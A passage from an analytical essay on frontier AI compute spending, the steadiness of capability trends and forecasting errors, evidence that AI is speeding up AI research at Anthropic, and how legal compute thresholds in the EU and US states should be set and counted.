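Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would allow more estimates of this kind. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter alone. These totals cover all compute, and repeating the calculation would require the R&D portion and the training compute of each Claude model.

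Epoch AI estimates from press leaks that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025. R&D took about 60% of its compute spending, compared with 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had far fewer sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. If half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to R&D compute, the company spent about as much on R&D compute in three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024. A $270 million training run would cost about 5% of that quarterly R&D spending.

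The number of chips a developer has is a poor guide to how many attempts it can make, because it may rent some of them to others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI, which SpaceX now owns, had the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 of them for up to $15 billion a year.

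Larger budgets have not reliably bought better models among the leading companies. Anthropic's bill for cloud compute was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its models had the lead in programming for much of that time. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate for Meta's frontier lab was the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s, not far below Anthropic's 1.2 million, but Meta was still trying to catch up in 2026. (The ranges around both estimates are wide, and Meta had shifted its compute towards frontier AI only late in the year.)

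This counts against the simplest form of the milestone view, but luck isn't the obvious explanation. If results depended mainly on luck, the companies would often change places. A lead that lasts through several releases suggests better judgement about what to try. Money also seems to matter more when the gap in spending is larger. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that greater efficiency can make up for a gap that large.

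## Industry-wide trends and the forecasting record

Companies get very unequal results from their compute, but the best available model has improved at a fairly steady pace. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The length of the tasks AI models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. Even so, most forecasters underestimated recent progress, at least partly because the trend had just steepened and they didn't know whether that would last.

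### How the index and the time horizon work

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near 0% and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI gets round this by combining existing scores from many benchmarks and estimating each model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty. A simplified version of such a method assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

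If model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%, B is two units more capable than A. If B scores 12% on a hard benchmark and model C scores 50%, C is two units more capable than B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. A 14-point difference is therefore slightly larger than the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

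Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record at release, and calculates a range that should contain the next record score 90% of the time. With data up to 1 September 2026, the line reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. The bottom of that range is three months behind the trend, and the top is five months ahead. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a record of 174, just inside the top of the range. Even if the trend had not changed, the next record-setting model would score that high about one time in twenty.

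The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One such curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A model completes tasks of length h half the time. If h is 27 hours and β is 0.7, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 3.7 hours, so its 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon.

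In March 2025 the best 50% horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year.

As with compute multipliers, how steady progress looks depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The index rises linearly while the time horizon rises exponentially, though both cover much the same models. Forecasters can test whether the next point falls on the trend.

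### A change in the trend

Epoch AI fits two trend lines to its index because a single line doesn't fit the data. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Progress clearly sped up, though exactly when and by how much is uncertain.

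It is less clear how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI tested for it on four measures of ability and found it in three. Those three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

Each line was a good guide within its own period, but a forecaster who extended the older one would have been badly wrong. The older line reaches only about 146 by November 2026, 22 points below the newer line and 28 below the actual record. At the newer rate, 28 points is nearly two years of progress.

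The change in slope coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and nobody could have predicted its date or size from the earlier data points. If reasoning models were a rare and very valuable discovery, the lottery view explains the change in slope, and the milestone view explains the years before and after it.

Forecasters also can't recognise a change in the rate of progress straight away. If the rate doubled overnight from 14 points a year to 28, new records would pull ahead of the old trend line by about 1.2 points a month, and would take about five months to reach the top of Epoch AI's range. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a further speed-up was possible but too early to confirm. Claude Fable 5.2's score would fit a speed-up, but it is a single model, and the index typically has an error of a few points either way.

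### How failures disappear from the curve

Epoch AI fits its two lines to 23 of the roughly 230 models in its data. The others don't affect the lines. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score of 133. Ten days later OpenAI released o3, which scored 147, a full year's progress higher. Meta's failure with Maverick didn't affect the trend, and its unreleased Behemoth model isn't in the data.

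Pooling of this kind can make an unreliable process look reliable. If five developers each have a 60% chance of producing a successful model in a given period, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%. An observer who saw only the best model would conclude that success is nearly certain, even though each developer fails 40% of the time.

A rough check using Epoch AI's data suggests that the trend depended little on OpenAI's success, even though OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models on the newer line. If every OpenAI model had failed and the other developers had released exactly what they did, the record between late January 2025 and June 2026 would never have been more than about six points lower, which is five months of progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would have brought the record back to its actual level in June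 2026. Globaia, a group that charts global trends, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one developer to another.

This check's weakness is that it assumes the other companies would have released the same models. Several of them built reasoning models only after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. The check therefore suggests that the industry can keep progressing despite one company's failed runs, but not that it could have made the same progress without that company's best idea.

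Shared methods weaken the protection in another way. Suppose that all five developers rely on the same technique. In four periods out of five it works well, and each developer has a 70% chance of success. In the fifth it stalls, and each has a 20% chance. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all five fail is now

0.8 × 0.3^5 + 0.2 × 0.8^5 ≈ 6.7%

That is about what three independent developers would achieve. Long stalls also become far more likely. If luck is independent, the chance that all five developers fail three periods in a row is about one in a million. If a stall lasts three periods once it begins, that chance rises to about 0.7%.

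When AI developers share a mistake, it can be harder to notice than when progress stalls across the industry. In the two years before DeepMind's Chinchilla work, many developers were training on too little data, but the best model kept improving, and there was no better-trained rival to compare it with. A smooth curve shows only that at least one developer kept succeeding, not how much better the whole industry might have done.

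### The forecasting record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

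| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
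| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more bullish than most. His time-horizon forecast of about 6 hours by the end of 2026 was better than the field's and seemed on track in October. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

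Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's account, what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described an especially rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting an annualised $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

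### Chance or a wrong trend?

All six forecasts in the table were too low or too late. If the errors were independent bad luck, equally likely to fall in either direction, all six would fall in the same direction only 3% of the time. But the questions are far from independent. A forecaster who expects slow progress in AI will be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so the six misses may reflect little more than a single mistake.

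Sorting the errors by forecaster makes them look more like mistakes about the trend. Superforecasters consistently predicted slower progress than occurred, while *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress. Chance would have given each a mixture of overestimates and underestimates.

A single lucky breakthrough could also push every forecast off in the same direction, but a one-off jump would leave a constant gap between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, the gap grew from about 5 points in September 2024 to 12 a year later and 20 the year after that. Most of the error therefore came from a change in slope, which makes the gap widen over time.

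Todd's explanation of his own misses is consistent with this. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or revert, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also underestimated what small scores imply on a logarithmic curve, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate. He would have had no reason to expect that improvement if the earlier errors had been pure chance.

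A forecaster who thought trends of 6 and 14 points a year equally likely, and so predicted their average, 10, was going to be wrong either way. A forecast with two peaks would have shown the uncertainty that this average hid. Averaging many training runs can similarly hide that some seeds learn a skill and others don't.

In mathematics, forecasters misjudged how far AI's abilities would extend as well as how fast they would grow. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, and AI did so more than a year before that date. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

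The record covers only one short period, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. The record partly supports the milestone view, because people who followed the correct trend did quite well. But in early 2025 they had only a few months of data to identify that trend.

### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The slope of the trend may have changed again by late 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

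*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

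The finding also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, which was another underestimate.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect on human work more directly. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic had released the two models only four months apart. But this was a small pilot with one task, and participants could presumably see quickly whether a change had helped. Research in which a single test takes weeks may gain much less.

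### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

An AI system that writes code ten times as fast doesn't make a training run finish ten times as fast, so its effect on research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Better models come from more training compute as well as better recipes. If compute growth hasn't sped up, doubling overall progress requires recipes to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

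rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, improving recipes two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers find the easier improvements sooner, so each later one takes more work. Cotra therefore guesses that the true figure may now be about ten. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

Such large speed-ups are disputed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that an Anthropic model had made the company's staff work even four times as fast. He was discussing an older model, so he and Cotra could both be right.

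Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that experiment compute stayed the same. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has good reason to buy K times as much compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI leaves 44% for AI itself.

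According to Lorica, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But a company could keep increasing its training compute at the old rate while greatly expanding its experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so it could probably afford to do this. Still, Tadepalli's argument holds only if the compute available for experiments has grown faster than before, and the public evidence doesn't show whether it has.

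The choice of formula matters even more for the future than for the past. Suppose experiment compute stays fixed while AI multiplies research labour. In the right-hand column, labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, and the rate of progress is 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute), where both inputs start at 1.

| Research labour | Progress if labour substitutes fairly well | Progress if labour substitutes poorly |
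|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 100 times as much | 10 times as fast | 1.98 times as fast |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 times as fast |

People who expect a bottleneck can point to the ablation studies, in which small tests sometimes failed to predict what a change would do at a larger scale. If each idea needs a $27 million test, a company with $270 million can try only ten, however many its researchers propose.

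The counterargument is that researchers waste a good deal of compute, and AI could help them waste less. It can find bugs before a run starts, keep chips from sitting idle and get more information from small tests. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

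METR's result is hard to reconcile with the tightest version of the bottleneck, because if recipes at Anthropic are improving two and a half times as fast as before, that already exceeds the limit in the right-hand column. Either labour substitutes for compute better than that column assumes, or Anthropic has also expanded its experiments faster. In the second case, the speed-up would depend on continued access to more chips. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many near-frontier experiments Anthropic ran each month before and after the speed-up, and how much compute they used.

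### What to forecast

A forecaster who holds the milestone view would extend the trend line at 14 points a year, from 168 in November 2026 to 196 in November 2028, with a fairly narrow range around it. Epoch AI publishes its own range only up to January 2027.

If the lottery view is right, the forecast range should be wider, because another discovery could change the slope or the current method could stop producing gains. Since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the index's slope has clearly changed once and perhaps a second time in 2026. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is between 40% and 65%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one or two events, but the chance is far too high to justify a narrow range.

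Suppose the forecaster gives a 25% chance that progress falls back to 6 points a year, a 50% chance that it stays at 14, and a 25% chance that it doubles to 28. After two years, the index stands at 180, 196 or 224. The middle forecast is the same as before, but the index could end up 28 points above it and only 16 below. A company or government that planned only for 196 would have a 50% chance of being poorly prepared.

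Slower growth in compute would lower all of these numbers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it as quickly. The time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, though the forecast period has not ended. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and progress to slow as a result, before accounting for any help from AI.

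The size of the effect depends on where software improvements come from. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, that better recipes and data have the same effect as a further tenfold increase each year, and that the index rises with the logarithm of the combined growth. If compute growth then fell to twofold a year and software progress were unaffected, the index would rise by about 11 points a year instead of 14. If software progress depends on experiments and its yearly gain also fell, from tenfold to about threefold, the index would rise by only 7 points a year, and the time horizon would take about 7 months to double. On the lottery view, fewer experiments would also make the next change of slope less likely, or at least later.

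AI that runs many more experiments would have the opposite effect, especially if the value of ideas is heavy-tailed. But extra experiments help less if they are badly chosen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. And without more compute, running ten times as many experiments means making each a tenth of the size. The company with $270 million could run ten thousand tests at $27,000 each, but it would be more likely to miss ideas that work only at scale.

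If neither limit holds progress back, it could compound, because better models would speed up work on their successors. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. A forecaster who gives that outcome even a 5% chance needs a distribution with a very long upper tail.

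## Compute thresholds in law

A legal threshold has to be a single number, while a forecast can give a wider range when a trend is uncertain. The European Union chose 10^25 FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois chose 10^26. Under these laws, a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on duties such as testing the model or reporting accidents. Unlike some proposed caps, the laws don't forbid large training runs. The $270 million run, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would cross both thresholds. At the same chip prices, a run that just reached the European threshold would cost about $22.5 million.

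### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
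| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's, plus registration of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets the Act's underlying test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for an estimate of training compute before the large pretraining run starts.

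The developer may then argue that its model won't be among the most advanced, and it may support this with forecasts of benchmark scores from scaling laws. It can't avoid the duties by promising safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. (A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps to identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties concerning documentation and copyright.)

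The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments postponed rules for other kinds of AI system and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to investigate and fine developers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. The office may struggle to use these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

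Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes two tiers of duties under New York's law. Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also register and publish a safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The larger fine is about 1% of the cost of the $270 million run.

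The United States has no equivalent federal law. A 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it is no longer in force. A newer order sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). As of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law with general rules for private AI systems (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). The state laws apply well beyond state borders because they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use.

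### The case for a first filter

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and estimates of risk would track danger more closely than compute does. But these are much harder to carry out than measuring compute, and a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet. A model's users are easy to count, but they can't be counted until the model is released.

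They argue that compute is also fairly hard to manipulate, because a developer who trains the same design with less compute will generally get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. Compute also costs money, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

Heim and Koessler want to use the threshold only to select which models regulators and developers examine closely, and to choose each model's safeguards based on the results. They would allow some precautions to start at the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would then have to do some paperwork and testing. Regulators may not look at all at a dangerous model that stays below it.

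Scaling laws only partly support the case for compute thresholds. They show that more compute reliably lowers a model's loss when the training recipe is fixed, but a regulator has to compare models that different developers trained with different recipes.

### The case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, so a fixed threshold can soon become obsolete. A fixed threshold also ignores what happens after training. For example, giving a model more attempts at a problem can raise its chance of success without adding to its training compute.

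Some capable models fall below the legal thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Even small efficiency improvements can move a model below a threshold. If the company with $270 million found three 1.2× improvements whose effects multiplied, it could make the same model with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state laws would no longer cover that model.

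Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see thresholds as a first filter, which can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a final verdict on a model's safety. They also expect efficiency to improve gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Ansari takes a middle position, arguing that thresholds are useful for a first screening but can't regulate what people do with a model afterwards.

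The reply about gradual change is less convincing than the one about purpose. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in two years. None of the laws adjusts its threshold automatically. The Commission can change the EU threshold, but it has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since the Act took effect in August 2024.

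It is unclear whether the EU threshold should rise or fall. New York's law concerns a fixed level of harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A threshold for that purpose should fall as training recipes improve. The EU test instead compares a model with the most advanced models, which the European Commission says is not a fixed level of capability. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 in two years to keep pace with the largest models.

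### How variance changes the right level

Suppose that regulators could measure dangerous capability on a single scale, and that a model's score were

score = 10 × (log₁₀ compute − 25) + noise

All the numbers about this scale are invented. The average model scores 0 at 10^25 FLOP and 10 at 10^26, and any model that scores 10 or more is dangerous. The noise is the gap between a model's score and the average for its compute. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

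The regulator wants a model exactly at the threshold to have no more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The average score at the threshold must therefore be 10 − 1.645σ, which gives

log₁₀ threshold = 26 − 0.1645 × σ

Raising σ from 2 to 8 lowers the threshold by about 90%, from 4.7 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the average model is equally dangerous in both cases.

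| Training compute (FLOP) | Average score | Chance of danger if σ = 2 | Chance of danger if σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10^24 | −3.2 | Practically none | 5% |
| 10^25 | 0 | Practically none | 11% |
| 4.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 | 5% | 34% |
| 10^26 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^27 | 20 | Practically certain | 89% |

The lower threshold covers many harmless models. Suppose developers train 100 models between the two levels, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If σ is 8, the lower threshold covers about 17 dangerous models and 83 harmless ones. If σ is 2, it covers fewer than one dangerous model on average, so nearly all of the extra effort is wasted.

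By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. A year later, only a handful exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring. A threshold ten times lower can therefore cover several times as many models. Any fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each model Epoch AI had identified by June 2025.

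How large is the noise in reality? The random seed contributes very little to it. In the experiments on repeated runs, a seed one standard deviation better than average was worth about 2% more compute, or perhaps 8% at the scale of the $270 million run. On the invented scale, that is between 0.1 and 0.3 points. If nothing else varied, the threshold could stay close to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. (A specific dangerous skill may vary more than average ability does, as it did in the experiments where only some seeds learned to add long numbers.)

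Differences between training recipes matter far more. On this scale, a 10× compute multiplier is worth 10 points. The developer knows its own recipe and can test it on small models, so its forecast may have a σ of 2 or less. A regulator who knows only the amount of compute faces the whole spread between good and bad recipes, where a σ of 8 corresponds to a factor of about six in efficiency. The developer can therefore predict the result of a training run much better than the regulator can. Regulators could narrow this gap by asking developers to report their forecasts as well as their compute.

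The lottery view suggests that very large surprises are less rare than the bell curve assumes. Suppose σ is 2, but one developer in twenty has found a 10× improvement that the others lack. If the regulator accepts a 5% risk, such discoveries lower the threshold from 4.7 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it accepts only a 1% risk, they lower the threshold from 3.4 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator worried about these discoveries therefore has to set a much lower threshold to get the same protection.

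A small risk per model can also add up. If twenty developers each train a model just below the threshold, and each model has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one is.

### Which compute counts

A threshold also needs a rule for which compute to count. The European Commission tells developers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for generating synthetic data (training data produced by another model) that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

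The Commission doesn't count compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments in data generation and exploratory research that leads to better training methods. It also doesn't count compute used for safety tests or for training teacher models, the larger models that developers use in distillation. Its examples don't include abandoned training runs. If a developer resumes from a checkpoint, the compute up to that point presumably counts, because it contributed to the finished model. If the developer starts from scratch and keeps only what its engineers learned, the failed run probably doesn't count.

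In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project before the final system exists, including teacher models and discarded branches of training. They worry mainly that narrow rules let developers understate a model's cost. They point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted $6 million budget for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, from which V3 partly learned. They would exempt most resources that are freely available to everyone, as well as work that only reduces risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it.

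In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief on measuring compute. Casper and colleagues say it leaves out teacher models. The Commission's draft guidelines counted them, but the final version doesn't.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, the narrowest option. In 2024 they argued that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that no scaling laws covered it. Both reasons have since weakened, because companies now spend far more on reinforcement learning and researchers have fitted scaling curves to it. They also objected that developers fine-tune one model many times, so someone would have to redo the count each time, and this practical objection still holds.

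The choice of rule can decide whether a law applies. The table applies three rules to an invented project, with amounts in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Use of compute | Amount | Heim and Koessler | European Commission, final text | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | No | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1 | No | Counts | Counts |
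| Abandoned branch of training | 3 | No | Probably not | Counts |
| Failed experiments in data generation | 1 | No | No | Counts |
| Teacher model | 10 | No | No | Counts |
| Safety tests | 1 | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **6** | **9** | **23** |

The same model is below 10^26 FLOP under the first two rules and well above it under the third. Measurement errors are a minor problem by comparison. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which is only about one point on the invented danger scale.

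### Should losing draws count?

Suppose a company trains ten models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, using a different untested recipe for each, and one turns out very well. A rival learns the successful recipe and trains the same model once. Each company's successful run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but counting every attempt raises the first company's total to 2 × 10^26 and leaves the rival's unchanged.

The two models are equally dangerous, so a regulator who wants to judge the model should count only the compute used in the successful run. But if the lottery view is right, the nine failed runs were part of what it took to get the new capability, and the successful run used only a tenth of the total compute. A regulator who wants to know which developers can produce the next dangerous model should therefore count all ten runs. The rival could copy a recipe, but it hasn't shown that it has enough compute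 to find one.

On the milestone view, it matters less whether a regulator counts the final run or the experiments. If experiments always took about the same multiple of the final run's compute, the regulator could count either one and adjust the threshold to match. But Denain and Wu's estimates imply that total R&D compute spending was between about four and ten times the cost of the final runs, so the multiple isn't very stable.

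If every attempt counted, a cautious developer that runs many small tests before a large one would have a higher count than a reckless developer that skips them. One experiment may also contribute to several models, and any way of dividing its compute among them is somewhat arbitrary. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether basic research should count. They propose that developers submit an itemised report, with a reason for everything left out, for auditors to check.

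### Capability tests and company-level triggers

A capability test avoids the problem of noise by measuring what a model can do, whatever its recipe. It can work well as a second step after a low compute threshold. Of the 100 models between the two invented thresholds, 17 are dangerous when σ is 8. A test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones would flag about 14 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones, so 22 developers would face the full duties instead of 100. The test would miss about three dangerous models.

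But the test comes after the developer has trained the model, which is too late to protect against theft or accidents during training. Forecasts could partly solve this problem, and the EU already accepts them as evidence, but they are least reliable for new and specific dangers.

Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. Casper and colleagues mention this as a way to handle families of closely related models, where imposing separate duties for each model would be repetitive. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on R&D compute exceeds a threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of $1 billion, OpenAI would easily have qualified in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai would have fallen far short.

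Such a trigger includes failed runs, experiments and unreleased models without anyone assigning them to a product. A company's duties would also be more stable. For example, OpenAI would still have been covered when it released GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the lottery view this is a considerable advantage, because the regulator would already be watching the companies that make the most draws and wouldn't need to guess which draw will succeed.

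The main weakness of a spending trigger is that it would miss a developer that cheaply copies another's dangerous capability. A compute threshold might miss it too. The spending trigger would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless research, and it would need to distinguish R&D from serving customers, which companies don't always separate in the same way in their accounts.

The state laws use a different company-level trigger, $500 million in revenue. Revenue shows whether a company can afford the duties, but it is a poor measure of how much research the company does. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the stricter tier.

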